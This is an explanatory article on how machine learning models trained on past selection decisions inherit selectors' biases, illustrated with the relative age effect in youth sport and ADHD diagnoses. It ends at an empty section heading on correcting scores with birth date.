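# When Machine Learning Models Are Trained on Past Selection Decisions: Lessons from the Relative Age Effect

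## Background: labels that record earlier decisions

Schools, employers and sports clubs keep records of the people they accepted and rejected. An organisation can fit a machine learning model to those records and use it to score new applicants. The model learns from the earlier decisions, so it picks up whatever the selectors rewarded, including what they rewarded by mistake.

For example, a professional football academy in Germany decides each season which boys move up to the next age group and which it releases. For *Prediction of talent selection in elite male youth soccer across 7 seasons* (2024), Altmann, Ruf and colleagues gathered 980 sets of measurements on 409 of the academy's players, from the under-12s to the under-19s. The measurements covered sprinting, jumping, ball skills, psychological tests, injuries, age and playing position. The researchers then trained models to predict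 from this data which boys the academy kept.

They wanted to find out which measurements are associated with selection, and past decisions are the right data for that question. A problem arises if the academy runs new triallists through such a model and treats the score as a measure of talent. The score measures how closely a boy resembles those the coaches kept before, whereas the academy presumably wants to know how good he will be at twenty-five.

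Tong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for age-specific talent identification in Chinese youth football*, tested 398 children aged seven to twelve at a training camp in Yunnan. They trained a model to predict whether provincial coaches had classed each child as elite, and proposed using it as a second opinion that could flag overlooked players. They also noted that if coaches have always undervalued mental toughness, a model trained on their choices will give it little or no weight. Tang, Wei and Tan (2026), in *The Role of Machine Learning in Talent Identification for Team Sports*, reviewed 27 studies of young athletes and described predicting selection as the field's main task.

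### Features, labels and loss

Both football models are products of supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the answer attached. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the introduction to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describe it as induction: the computer draws a general rule from specific cases, in the hope that the rule will also hold for cases it has not met. The *features* are what the model receives about each person, here the test results. The *label* is the answer attached to each example, here "kept" (1) or "released" (0). The *loss* is a penalty for each wrong or inexact prediction, and training consists of searching for the model with the smallest average loss. In symbols, with features X, label Y, model f and loss ℓ, training tries to minimise

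Risk(f) = E[ ℓ( f(X), Y ) ],

where E stands for the average over the population.

Suppose 100 boys have identical test results and the coaches kept 30 of them. The model cannot tell these boys apart, so it must give them all the same score q. If the loss is the squared difference between score and label, the average loss for the group is 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is smallest at q = 0.3. More data or a better algorithm will only bring the score nearer to 0.3. The *learned objective* is the score that a model's training labels define for it to predict or maximise. Here it is the probability that these coaches would keep a boy with these results. Talent affects this probability only to the extent that the coaches perceived it and acted on it.

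A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality that matters. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the quality that decision-makers care about, which no dataset contains, and Y for the recorded label that a model predicts instead. Organisations often use a proxy because they already have it on file. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, give the example of American health programmes that wanted to find the patients in greatest medical need but used models that predicted medical costs, which billing departments already recorded. In other fields, people have not agreed on what a better label would be. *Artificial or intelligent?*, a paper on machine learning in the selection of medical students, calls the choice of a training target perhaps the greatest challenge, because the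 profession has not agreed on what makes a good doctor.

A flaw in the label does more harm than a flaw in a feature. If sprint time is a feature and the stopwatch adds a tenth of a second to every sprint, the model adjusts for the error during training. It can't correct a faulty label this way, because training fits its predictions to the label. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan therefore warn that a bias in the label is certain to bias the predictions, relative to the quality the designers had in mind.

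The usual accuracy check will not expose the fault either. Developers train the model on part of the data and test how well it predicts the rest, but the labels in both parts come from the same coaches. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, in which developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A model that perfectly predicted an academy's decisions would repeat every mistake its coaches made. Zhou, Arede and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Artificial intelligence in football talent identification* that the youth models they reviewed tend to find players who fit the present system and may miss those who could become outstanding later.

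### Three routes from selection to label

Earlier decisions can affect a label in more than one way, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Suppose two twelve-year-olds, Ben and Karl, are equally able, but the academy has only one place and gives it to Ben.

In the simplest case, the label is the decision itself. Ben's row in the file ends in a 1 and Karl's in a 0, although the boys are equally good. This is called a *selection label*, and both football models above use it. The practice is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s a staff member at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to screen applicants, and adjusted it until its scores closely tracked the selection panel's gradings. The program marked down women and people with non-European-sounding names. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, the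 program introduced no new bias and reflected what was "already in the system". A model trained on selection labels learns to reproduce the selectors' preferences, which directly distorts its scores.

An academy might hope to escape this by waiting for a real outcome, say the result of a skills test that its players take at eighteen. Ben's row then holds a test result. Karl's is blank, because he left six years earlier. These are *selective labels*, outcome labels that exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. The standard example comes from the courts, which can observe whether a defendant commits an offence while on bail only if a judge grants bail. A model trained on such a file estimates

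E[ Y | X = x, D = 1 ],

the average outcome among people with features x who got through (D = 1 marks a favourable decision). The academy needs the average for everyone with features x. The two agree if, among boys with the same test results, the coaches' choice had nothing to do with how the boys would later turn out. That is a lot to assume of coaches who watch matches, talk to parents and notice things that no test measures. Selective labels also make it hard to judge whether a new model beats the old selectors, since, as D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes, the data for the comparison come from "the very decision system we seek to improve". This route leads to the problem of missing outcomes.

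Now suppose somebody finds Karl and gives him the same test at eighteen. The file has no blanks left, but the comparison is still unfair because Ben has had six years of good coaching and strong opponents, and Karl has not. Liu and colleagues express this with potential outcomes. Each person has an outcome that would follow a favourable decision, Y(1), and one that would follow an unfavourable decision, Y(0), but we observe only one of them. The file contains Y(1) for Ben and Y(0) for Karl. Since the boys started equal, any systematic gap between pairs like them is an effect of selection, but a model trained on the file will attribute it to whatever features got Ben chosen.

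Outcomes altered by selection become a bigger problem when the model makes the selections, because its scores then help produce the results that seem to confirm them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a video. The platform therefore displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A prediction is *performative* when using the model changes the data it later receives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that this happens whenever a prediction concerns people, which seems too strong, since a forecast that nobody reads or acts on changes nothing. An academy that picks players by score does act on its forecasts, and if it later trains a new model on the results, the old model's effects carry over into the new one, creating a retraining loop.

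Real labels often combine these routes. A professional contract at eighteen is both an outcome and a decision by coaches. The academy offers contracts only to players it has kept and spent years preparing.

### Birth date as a tracer

An *artifact* is a pattern in a label that comes from how selectors chose, not from the quality they were looking for. A trait that affects who gets in but has no bearing on that quality would help show how much of the label is an artifact, and date of birth comes close to being such a trait.

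Youth sport groups children by age, using a *cut-off date* to separate the groups. With a cut-off of 1 January, a child born on 2 January plays in the same group as one born almost a year later, on 30 December. Researchers divide the selection year into four *birth quarters*, from Q1, the oldest children, born in the first three months after the cut-off, to Q4, the youngest. The *relative age effect* is the over-representation, among those selected, of people born soon after the cut-off. *40 years of relative age effects in sport* (Kelly, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) traces the study of this effect to work on Canadian ice hockey in the mid-1980s. As a rough guide to the effect's size, it cites elite junior hockey and football squads in which about 40% of players were born in Q1 and about 12.5% in Q4. An even spread would put about 25% in each quarter.

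Birth date is a good tracer for artifacts because it is close to arbitrary and known exactly. Births vary somewhat with the season, but there is little reason to think that children born in one month have more talent for football than those born in another. Ability, effort and family support have to be estimated, while a date of birth is recorded on the registration form and doesn't depend on a coach's opinion.

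Third, the advantage depends on a rule that officials can change. A child born on 10 September falls in Q3 if the cut-off is 1 January and in Q1 if it is 1 September. Moving the date doesn't change the child, or the weather and family circumstances that go with a September birth, so if the advantage moves with the cut-off, the grouping rule is responsible. In English squash's talent pathway, players change age band on their own birthdays, so no fixed date favours anyone, and Kelly and colleagues report that the pathway shows no relative age effect. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't settle it, because the early work on hockey also looked at volleyball players and found no relative age effect among them.

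To judge whether selectors favoured older children, researchers need to compare the birth dates of the players chosen with those of the players available to choose from. Delorme, Boiché and Raspaud (2010), in *Relative Age Effect in Elite Sports*, examined the birth dates of all 1.8 million male players licensed in French football and warned that the usual statistical test can make the recruitment of professionals look discriminatory when it may not be. If the younger children in each age group are already scarce among registered players, a club that chose from those players at random would still end up with a squad skewed towards the older ones.

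The selectors' aim also matters. An older ten-year-old may well be the better player now, and a coach who wants to win Saturday's match makes no mistake in picking him. The age advantage becomes an artifact when someone treats that choice as evidence of lasting ability. Birth date also works as a tracer only if someone records it. Tong and colleagues had no exact birth dates in their data, so they could not tell how much of the weight their models placed on sprinting and jumping reflected being older.

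### Odds ratio and AUC

Two statistics recur in this field, and both can be illustrated with an invented age group, the *example cohort*. It has 4,000 children, 1,000 in each birth quarter. Ability follows the same standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) in every quarter. Coaches see only a score, which equals ability plus 0.375 for Q1, plus 0.125 for Q2, minus 0.125 for Q3 and minus 0.375 for Q4. They select the children with the top 10% of scores. On average, they choose 169 children from Q1, 114 from Q2, 73 from Q3 and 44 from Q4.

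The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For a Q1 child the odds of selection are 169 to 831, or 0.203, and for a Q4 child they are 44 to 956, or 0.046. The *odds ratio* is the first divided by the second, about 4.4, and a value of 1 would mean that birth quarter made no difference. The Q1 child is about 3.8 times as likely to be selected (169 against 44), though the odds ratio is easily misread as "4.4 times as likely". The two figures are close only when selection is rare in both groups.

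*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model sorts people. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Tang and colleagues give the conventional reading, in which 0.50 means no discrimination, 0.70 to 0.80 is acceptable, and anything above 0.90 is outstanding. A model's AUC also depends on which label defines a positive case. In the example cohort, a model that uses only each child's birth quarter and ranks older children higher has an AUC of about 0.64 when the label is the coaches' selections. Its AUC would be 0.50 if the label instead marked the 10% of children with the most ability.

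## How a cut-off date distorts who is selected

In the example cohort, the coaches want to select for ability, but the score they see includes a bonus for age. A child needs a score of about 1.33 to finish in the top 10%. A Q1 child's score is 0.375 above his ability, so an ability of 0.96 gets him in, while a Q4 child needs an ability of 1.71. About 17% of children have an ability above 0.96 and 4.4% have one above 1.71, so the coaches choose 169 children from Q1 and 44 from Q4. Of the 400 children selected, about 42% come from Q1, 28% from Q2, 18% from Q3 and 11% from Q4.

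Coaches who could see ability directly would take about 100 children from each quarter. Coaches who rely on a score that includes the age bonus miss 27 of those 100 in Q3 and 56 in Q4, and give these 83 places, about a fifth of the squad, to less able children from Q1 and Q2.

The skew also depends on how strict the selection is. If the coaches kept the top half of the children, the same bonus would give Q1 32% of the places and Q4 18%. If they kept only the top 1%, Q1 would get 52% and Q4 7%. As a threshold rises along a normal curve, each further step excludes a larger proportion of the children still above it, so the same gap between two thresholds makes a bigger proportional difference. A national squad can therefore be far more skewed than a village team even if its selectors are no more biased.

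### Hockey, football, rugby and esports

Real squads can look much like the example cohort. Barnsley (2025), in *40-years of relative age effects*, revisited the Canadian hockey data that he and two co-authors used when they named the effect in 1985. Among 1,048 players on the 1983 rosters of two leading junior leagues, 41.5% came from Q1 and 9.7% from Q4. In the 2023 rosters, which he expanded to include a third league, the shares were again about 40% and 10%. He calls the comparison between the two years informal. The resemblance to the example cohort doesn't prove that hockey coaches overrate older boys by the same amount as in the example, because a smaller bonus combined with stricter or repeated selection would give similar shares.

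Barnsley's football figures provide a check on whether the cut-off date causes the skew. The selection year began on 1 August for the 1989 world youth tournaments, and on 1 January by 2023. Players born in the first quarter of the selection year dominated both times, so the favoured months changed with the cut-off.

Results from larger datasets are more mixed. Grund (2026), in *Cross-national and historical variation in relative age effects in professional football*, counted the birth quarters of 47,723 male professionals from 44 countries. Brustio, Cobley and colleagues (2026), in *Relative age effects in Rugby union and Rugby league*, combined 26 studies covering about 360,000 rugby players. Kang (2026), in *No relative age effect in professional esports*, examined 15,065 people who had won prize money in video-game tournaments.

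| Group | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example cohort | 42% | 28% | 18% | 11% | invented |
| Canadian junior hockey, 1983 | 41.5% | 30.0% | 18.7% | 9.7% | Barnsley |
| Professional football, men born 1985–2009 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 21.8% | 15.7% | Grund |
| Rugby, male players | 34.8% | 26.1% | 22.1% | 16.9% | Brustio and colleagues |
| Rugby, female players | 27.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.6% | Brustio and colleagues |
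| Professional esports | 24.0% | 24.7% | 26.0% | 25.4% | Kang |

Brustio and colleagues found an average odds ratio of 1.99 for male rugby players (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.43). Their "odds ratio" is the number of Q1 players divided by the number of Q4 players, assuming equal numbers of births in each quarter, so it corresponds to the example cohort's 3.8, not its 4.4.

The ratio varied widely around the average of 1.99. Brustio and colleagues estimate that 95.6% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences between settings rather than chance. Among English youth players alone, the ratio ranged from 1.23 in a sample of 216,256 to 7.33 in a sample of 81.

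The contrast between those two samples may partly reflect publication bias. Researchers who find nothing in a small sample often don't publish, so the small studies in print tend to be the ones with striking results. Brustio and colleagues saw this pattern in the male data and applied a standard correction called trim-and-fill, which estimates the results of the missing studies and adds them to the average. The ratio fell to 1.32 (1.02 to 1.73). For female players, they found no sign of missing studies, and the ratio was 1.15.

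But the correction may be too large. Elite squads are small and strict selection produces a large skew, so small studies would tend to show large effects even if researchers published everything. Brustio and colleagues describe a Welsh dataset in which the ratio rose from about 2.7 in under-16 competition to 4.7 at regional level and about 12 at national level. But when they pooled all the studies of boys' rugby, the difference between local or regional teams and national ones was not statistically significant. The figure of 1.32 is a good reason not to treat 1.99 as typical of rugby, but it is a poor estimate for any particular squad.

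Football varies just as much. Grund grouped players by country and five-year birth period and subtracted the Q4 share from the Q1 share in each group. The difference averaged 17 percentage points and ranged from −16 to +41. Some of that range may come from wrong assumptions about cut-off dates. Grund assumed that every country except England and Wales starts its selection year in January, and found hardly any skew in Japan. Kang, however, lists April for Japan. If Japanese youth football follows the April date, Grund counted the youngest children in each selection year as the oldest.

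At the other extreme, Türkiye has one of the widest gaps. Kang found that the esports database listed 1 January as the birthday of 11.8% of the Turkish players with a recorded birth date, probably because someone had entered that date when only the year was known. Kang removed all such players from the analysis. Similar placeholders in a football database would inflate the Q1 count.

Grund also found that the gap within countries was about 9 points wider for players born in 2005–2009 than for those born in 1985–1989, despite four decades of research on the problem. But the youngest group was only 16 to 20 years old when he collected the data, and a player born in January had had up to eleven months longer to turn professional than one born in December of the same year. That head start would create a skew even if selection were unbiased. It can't easily explain the 6-point rise Grund found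 among players born in 2000–2004, although he warns that the database's growing coverage might have contributed.

The football and rugby figures both assume that births are spread evenly over the year. In esports, the same assumption would have led to a false finding. Compared with an even spread, Kang's sample had a slight but statistically significant surplus of late-born players. The surplus was no longer significant once Kang accounted for more babies being born in summer (p = 0.711, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 71% of the time).

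Esports players mostly rise through online rankings that match opponents by skill rather than age group, and body size hardly matters. The absence of a skew in their birth dates is therefore consistent with either age-grouping or physical size causing the relative age effect. Kang also had birth dates for only about a tenth of the players in the database, mostly the more successful ones.

The one exception to the null result was the group of 449 players born from 2006 onwards, of whom 30.3% came from Q1 and 18.5% from Q4. Kang thinks this deserves attention as esports builds more organised youth programmes. The head start that complicates Grund's youngest group also applies here and may explain part of the difference.

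### Choosing the comparison group

Delorme and colleagues objected that a skewed squad may merely reflect a skewed pool, and tested this on the 351 French players in France's first division in 2006–07. Of these, 108 were born in Q1 and 73 in Q4. The skew was statistically significant relative to the counts expected from national births (85 and 84), but not relative to those expected from the births of registered players (92 and 82).

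The clubs may still have recruited with bias. Relative to registered players, Q1 players were about 1.3 times as well represented as Q4 players, down from about 1.5 times relative to national births. However, a sample of 351 is too small to reliably distinguish a ratio of 1.3 from chance.

The imbalance among registered players was also less serious than its statistical significance suggested, because in a population of 1.8 million even a trivial difference is significant. Romann, Rüeger and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Relative Age Effects in Youth Football*, converted the French figures to odds ratios and found that all those from the under-10s upwards were below 1.22, which they class as negligible.

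Romann and colleagues addressed this objection with data on 101,991 young footballers registered in Switzerland. Across all boys' and mixed age groups, the ratio of Q1 to Q4 was 1.06, so the pool was nearly even. They then looked at how clubs sorted these children into teams. The ratio was 1.29 in first teams and 0.85 in the lowest teams, while teams formed without selection showed no obvious skew. A shortage of late-born children in Swiss football can't explain why clubs tended to put older children in first teams and younger ones in the lowest. The effect is small, but it comes from ordinary local clubs.

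The gap between early-born and late-born players can be much wider at higher levels of selection. *Selection biases in elite youth handball* (Thieschäfer, Schorer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,340 boys whom German regional coaches sent to national selection camps between 2010 and 2020. About 38% came from Q1 and 14% from Q4, although earlier research had found no practically important skew among club players of the same ages. *Inevitable Relative Age Effects in Different Stages of the Selection Process* (Lagestad, Steen and Dalen, 2018) used data on everyone who played football in Norway's Trøndelag region, and likewise found that selectors were more likely to pick early-born boys and girls.

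The relative age effect survives the objection that the skew already exists among players before selection in several places where researchers could check, but the objection still matters for other sports. Bilgiç and Güvenç (2024), in *The prevalence of relative age effects in a nationwide analysis*, studied 57,476 Turkish players of racket sports, from beginners to veterans, and found those born at the start of the year 1.63 times as well represented as those born at the end. A researcher who compared a Turkish tennis squad with national births would blame its selectors for a skew that largely existed before they chose anyone.

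Parents and children can produce such a skew even when coaches don't select players. Luxembourg's football clubs admit everyone who wants to play, and Simon, Carson and colleagues (2022), in *Low prevalence of relative age effects in Luxembourg's male and female youth*, found only a slight skew overall, but a ratio of 1.58 among the under-7s. Perhaps parents wait a year before enrolling a small five-year-old, or the child tries football once and doesn't go back.

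The available players are also the right comparison for a model trained on a coach's decisions, because its data contain only the children he considered. But to find out whether a sport loses late-born talent altogether, a researcher needs to compare against the national population, because the register no longer includes children who quit after an earlier rejection.

### Relative age and biological maturity

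Relative age is different from biological maturity, although people often confuse the two when they explain the effect by saying that older children are bigger. *Relative age* depends only on where a child's birthday falls relative to the cut-off date. *Biological maturity* is how far a child's body has progressed towards its adult form, and it varies a good deal among children of the same age. A December-born boy who has finished his growth spurt may be much taller than a January-born boy in the same age group who has yet to start his.

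The German handball data help separate the effect of birth date from that of early maturation. Thieschäfer and colleagues estimated the age at which each player had grown fastest. The selected boys had reached this point at 13.2 on average, compared with 14.1 for the typical German boy, so coaches were evidently favouring early developers. The 2,259 selected girls had matured at practically the same age as other German girls. They were nearly fifteen by the time of the camps and well past their growth spurts, so late developers had had time to catch up. Yet the girls' squads were still skewed by birth date, with about 35% of players from Q1 and 16% from Q4.

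Evidence from younger children supports this. Romann and colleagues found that the overall skew in their Swiss data was largest among the under-8s (1.44), years before puberty. At that age, a few extra months bring more growth, but also more experience, better coordination and a longer attention span.

Among the selected players, Q4 boys had matured about 0.21 years earlier than Q1 boys, and Q4 girls about 0.26 years earlier than Q1 girls. Thieschäfer and colleagues interpret this as compensation for being born late. A boy who is both late-born and a late developer has two disadvantages and seldom gets in, so the late-born boys who do get in tend to be early developers. By their figures, early maturity makes up for about a third of the 0.74-year age difference between Q1 and Q4 players.

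Some or all of that compensation could be measurement error. The researchers had no X-rays of the players' bones, so they estimated maturity with a formula based on age, weight, height and sitting height. They note that this formula tends to predict a later growth spurt the older a child is when measured. Q1 players were older at the camps, so the formula could have made them look like later developers even if they weren't.

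Kelly and colleagues regard relative age and maturity as separate factors that act independently. A coach who allows for one could still be misled by the other.

### How a temporary advantage becomes a real one

A few months matter less as children grow up. Romann and colleagues put the largest age difference within a selection year at about 12.5% of a child's age among the under-8s and 6% among the under-16s. The difference should hardly matter among adults, yet the professional footballers in Grund's study were still more than twice as likely to have been born in the first quarter of the selection year as in the last. One explanation is that early selection gives the older children lasting advantages.

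Barnsley describes how this could have worked in Edmonton, where he and a colleague analysed all 7,313 boys registered for minor hockey in 1983–84. Each year, coaches sorted the boys in each age division into tiers by skill. The older boys were concentrated in the top tiers. Those tiers generally had more practice, more games and better coaches, which help players improve.

Suppose that in the example cohort, good coaching raises the ability of every selected child by half a standard deviation, while the others stay as they were. By eighteen the age bonus has disappeared, and new selectors who measure ability perfectly choose the best 400 from the whole cohort. They choose 151 from Q1, 114 from Q2, 73 from Q3 and 63 from Q4, whereas without the coaching they would have chosen about 100 from each quarter. The Q1 players really are better by then, but many of them are better because selectors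 overrated them at ten and they received the coaching as a result.

Psychologists call this the *Matthew effect*, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. *Relative Age Effects in Male Cricket* distinguishes two related effects by whose expectations influence the result. In the *Pygmalion effect*, the expectations are other people's, for example when a coach believes that a boy is gifted and gives him more attention. In the *Galatea effect*, the boy's own belief makes him train harder or persist for longer. All three effects are part of the "social agents model" that Hancock and colleagues proposed to explain relative age effects.

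Dropout can widen the gap further. In Edmonton, Barnsley found no skew in participation up to the age of ten, but from eleven onwards fewer late-born boys took part, presumably because they had stopped enjoying it. In a separate study of more than 360,000 French footballers, summarised by Romann and colleagues, Delorme and colleagues found that late-born players were over-represented among those who quit. If the players who leave are mostly late-born, those who remain are older on average, even if no coach rejects anyone.

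These mechanisms are all plausible, but there is little evidence that they cause the lasting skew. *Exploring Relative Age Effects in Youth Ice Hockey* studied a single elite boys' team and condensed the material into five composite stories. Parents of both older and younger players thought that bigger boys got into better teams and then had more practice, although they attributed their own sons' size to genes rather than birth dates. Such accounts help to show how a mechanism would look to the people involved, but they can't show how much of the skew it causes.

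Some findings fit the Galatea effect badly. If success made older players more confident, early-born players should score higher on self-confidence. In *The relationships between relative age effect, personality constructs and achievement level*, a study of 151 elite Belgian footballers aged 15 to 18, later-born players scored slightly higher, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). This doesn't refute the theory, which is hard to test on players who have already come through selection, because late-born boys who lacked confidence may have dropped out before anyone tested them.

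Kelly, Zwenk and colleagues (2025), in *The Royal Netherlands Football Association (KNVB) relative age solutions project*, call the mechanisms behind the relative age effect "inconclusive and mainly hypothetical". The effects of better coaching, expectations and dropout are hard to separate because the three usually occur together and nobody assigns children to top-tier teams at random. The evidence that the grouping rule itself causes a skew is much better, but it doesn't show how much of the adult skew comes from each.

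### School tests and ADHD diagnoses

Schools also use cut-off dates, but almost every child has to attend, so the pool is close to the whole population and pupils who don't enjoy school can't drop out at eleven. The economists Bedard and Dhuey compared pupils in different countries and found that, years after starting school, the youngest in a school year still did worse in tests than the oldest. In *Why are the youngest in class more often prescribed pharmacological treatment*, Nicodemo, Nicoletti and Vidiella-Martin (2026) cite this work as evidence that season of birth isn't the cause, since similar gaps appear under different cut-off dates and in both hemispheres.

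A gap in test scores between older and younger classmates is hard to interpret. In England, where the cut-off is 1 September, a child born in late August is nearly a year younger on the day of the test than a classmate born in early September. The August child also started school at a younger age and has spent every year since among older children. Any of these could lower the August child's score, and being younger on the day of the test would do so even if the school had treated both children fairly.

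The same problem arises with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition marked by inattention, restlessness and impulsiveness, but here adults pick out the youngest children, the reverse of the skew in sport. Layton and colleagues reported that American children who were young for their school year were more likely to be diagnosed. *Individual child factors affecting the diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)*, a systematic review, lists twelve studies from a range of countries, all of which found this pattern. Frisira, Holland and Sayal (2024), in *relative age in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and autism spectrum disorder*, combined the available figures and estimated that the youngest pupils are 38% more likely than the oldest to be diagnosed and 28% more likely to receive medication.

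As in rugby, results differ widely from place to place. Frisira and colleagues list three Danish studies that found no effect. In Scotland, where parents can delay a child's entry to school, the youngest quarter did not have significantly more prescriptions than the oldest until researchers took account of children whose parents had held them back. Those children were about twice as likely as others to have treatment for ADHD. When parents can choose the school year, researchers can no longer reliably tell from a child's birth date which classmates the child is compared with.

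That comparison with classmates seems to matter. Nicodemo and colleagues cite two North American studies in which teachers' reports of ADHD symptoms changed abruptly at the cut-off date, while parents' reports did not. A teacher sees the child next to twenty-five others, mostly older, and may mistake ordinary immaturity for a disorder, while a parent has less reason to compare. However, parents' ratings also showed the effect in one German study that Frisira and colleagues include.

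Nicodemo and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes, using English medical records of children born between 2002 and 2010. They compared children born in July and August, who start school early, with children born in September and October, who start almost a year later. Four differences could contribute to the gap in prescriptions: entering school younger (E), being young relative to classmates (R), being younger when the researchers look (A), and having had an extra year of school (S). Comparing the two groups in the same school year removes S, and comparing them at the same age removes A:

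Gap in the same school year = E + R + A

Gap at the same age = E + R + S

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves S − A. Prescriptions become more common as children get older, so being younger should lower the figure, making A negative. An extra year of classroom demands should raise it, at least early on, making S positive. Since A and S have opposite signs, S − A can be close to zero only if both are small. Nicodemo and colleagues found that the difference had disappeared by the age of eight, which leaves E and R to explain the lasting gap. If starting school young harmed children through stress, early starters should also have more anxiety, but the researchers found only small effects on anxiety diagnoses and drugs. They conclude that relative age is the main cause, though not necessarily the only one.

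At the end of compulsory schooling, the early starters' prescription rate was still 40–50% higher. But when Nicodemo and colleagues counted only children receiving their *first* prescription, they found a gap at ages five to eight and none after nine. The difference among fifteen-year-olds therefore goes back to judgements that adults made in the first years of primary school, and a model trained on the teenagers' records would learn it as a current fact about them.

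## How a model learns the distortion from selection labels

A short formula can describe how coaches choose. Let A be a child's ability, b the age bonus that comes with the child's birth quarter, and ε everything else that sways the coaches on the day, such as a lucky goal. They pick the child if the total exceeds a threshold t:

S = 1 if A + b + ε > t, and S = 0 otherwise.

S is the selection label. In the example cohort, ε is zero, t is about 1.33, and b falls from 0.375 in Q1 to −0.375 in Q4.

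A model trained on the coaches' decisions receives S and a set of features X, such as sprint times and jump lengths, but neither A nor b. If it fits well, its score for a child with features x is the proportion of such children whom the coaches pick:

P(S = 1 | X = x) = P(A + b + ε > t | X = x).

Ability is only one part of the total that has to clear the threshold. If the features leave roughly the same, normally distributed uncertainty about every child's total, the score ranks children by

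E[A | X = x] + E[b | X = x],

which is expected ability plus expected age bonus. The labels don't separate the two terms, because a child who got in on ability and a child who got in on age both have a 1 in the file.

Suppose a Q1 child has an ability of 1.2 and a total of 1.575, while a Q4 child has an ability of 1.6 and a total of 1.225. The coaches pick the Q1 child and reject the Q4 child. A model that fits these decisions perfectly ranks the less able child higher, and this ranking counts as correct in training.

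Random inconsistency does less harm than the age bonus. If coaches sometimes pick a child on a whim, ε pulls the model's scores towards the middle without changing their order, and its effect averages out as records accumulate. The age bonus never averages out because it favours older children every season.

### Removing birth date, and adding it

An academy could delete birth date from the data, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness." *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) describes it as extremely easy to guarantee, but points out that a model can still pick up the bias through other features related to the deleted one.

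Whether deletion works depends on what the remaining features measure. The table shows which children a well-fitted model would select from the example cohort with each of five sets of features, if it took the 400 highest scorers.

| Features | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure ability | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pure ability and birth quarter | 169 | 114 | 73 | 44 |
| Test with the full age bonus | 169 | 114 | 73 | 44 |
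| Test with half the age bonus | 134 | 109 | 87 | 69 |
| Test with half the age bonus, and birth quarter | 169 | 114 | 73 | 44 |

Deleting birth dates works if the test measures only ability. The model then has no information about which children had the age bonus, so it selects about 100 from each quarter even though its labels are skewed. But older children tend to be taller and faster and to jump further, so real tests also measure some of the bonus. If a test result equals A + b, the same total that the coaches judge, the model reproduces their choices exactly, even without birth dates.

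Fairness researchers also use the term "proxies" for such features, but they mean stand-ins for the deleted attribute, not for the quality that matters. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure the strength of proxies by training a second model to predict the attribute from the other features. In the example cohort, the full-bonus test distinguishes Q1 from Q4 children with an AUC of only 0.70. That is too weak to work out a child's birthday, yet the test passes the entire skew on to the model. This can happen because the model only has to reward what the coaches rewarded, which doesn't require identifying the older children.

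The academy could go further and delete every feature related to birth date. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023), a classifier could still predict people's gender or race well after the researchers had removed the attribute and the features correlated with it, and the models became worse at their main task. According to *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), each deleted variable also takes useful information with it. Sprint times, for example, are related to age, but deleting them would also remove information about speed, which a football academy needs.

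Collecting more records of late-born children won't solve the problem either, because labels from the same coaches would have the same fault. Ceccon and colleagues altered the training data in seven datasets, on subjects ranging from credit risk to chest X-rays. They removed members of a disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, and varied how strongly the other features revealed group membership. They tested the models on unaltered data. Removing members did less harm than the literature had led them to expect, while wrong labels combined with features that revealed group membership could do far more harm. In the example cohort, 56 of the 100 most able Q4 children are labelled 0 but would have been labelled 1 on ability alone.

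Adding birth date to the model's inputs can increase the distortion. Suppose a test captures half of the age bonus, and the coaches are also influenced by things no test records, such as how grown-up a child looks. A Q1 child and a Q4 child both score 1.3 on the test. The Q1 child's ability is 1.11 and the Q4 child's is 1.49, but the coaches rate the Q1 child higher and select that child. A model that receives only the test result treats the two alike. If it also receives birth quarter, it learns that the coaches prefer the older of two children with equal results. The number of Q1 children it selects then rises from 134 to 169, while the number of Q4 children falls from 69 to 44.

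Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that a model trained to predict a flawed label will predict the true quality better if a feature is left out, provided two conditions hold. The first is that, among people who are alike on the other features, this feature is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true quality in the other. The second is that the model's prediction is linear in this feature.

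Their main example is a court that wants to predict crime but has records only of arrests. If two people have equally long arrest records, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. In their simulations, adding neighbourhood to the model improved predictions of arrests but worsened predictions of offending when neighbourhood had little bearing on behaviour. Birth quarter plays the same role as neighbourhood in the example of the two children with equal test results.

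Developers can check a feature's correlation with the label in their own data, but not its correlation with true quality, which nobody has recorded. The choice of features therefore rests partly on an assumption. That assumption is easier to defend for birth date than for neighbourhood, because birth date is close to arbitrary. But the theorem only compares a model that has the extra feature with one that doesn't. In the example, leaving out birth quarter is the better choice, yet it still gives Q1 almost twice as many places as Q4.

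### Using birth date to correct the score

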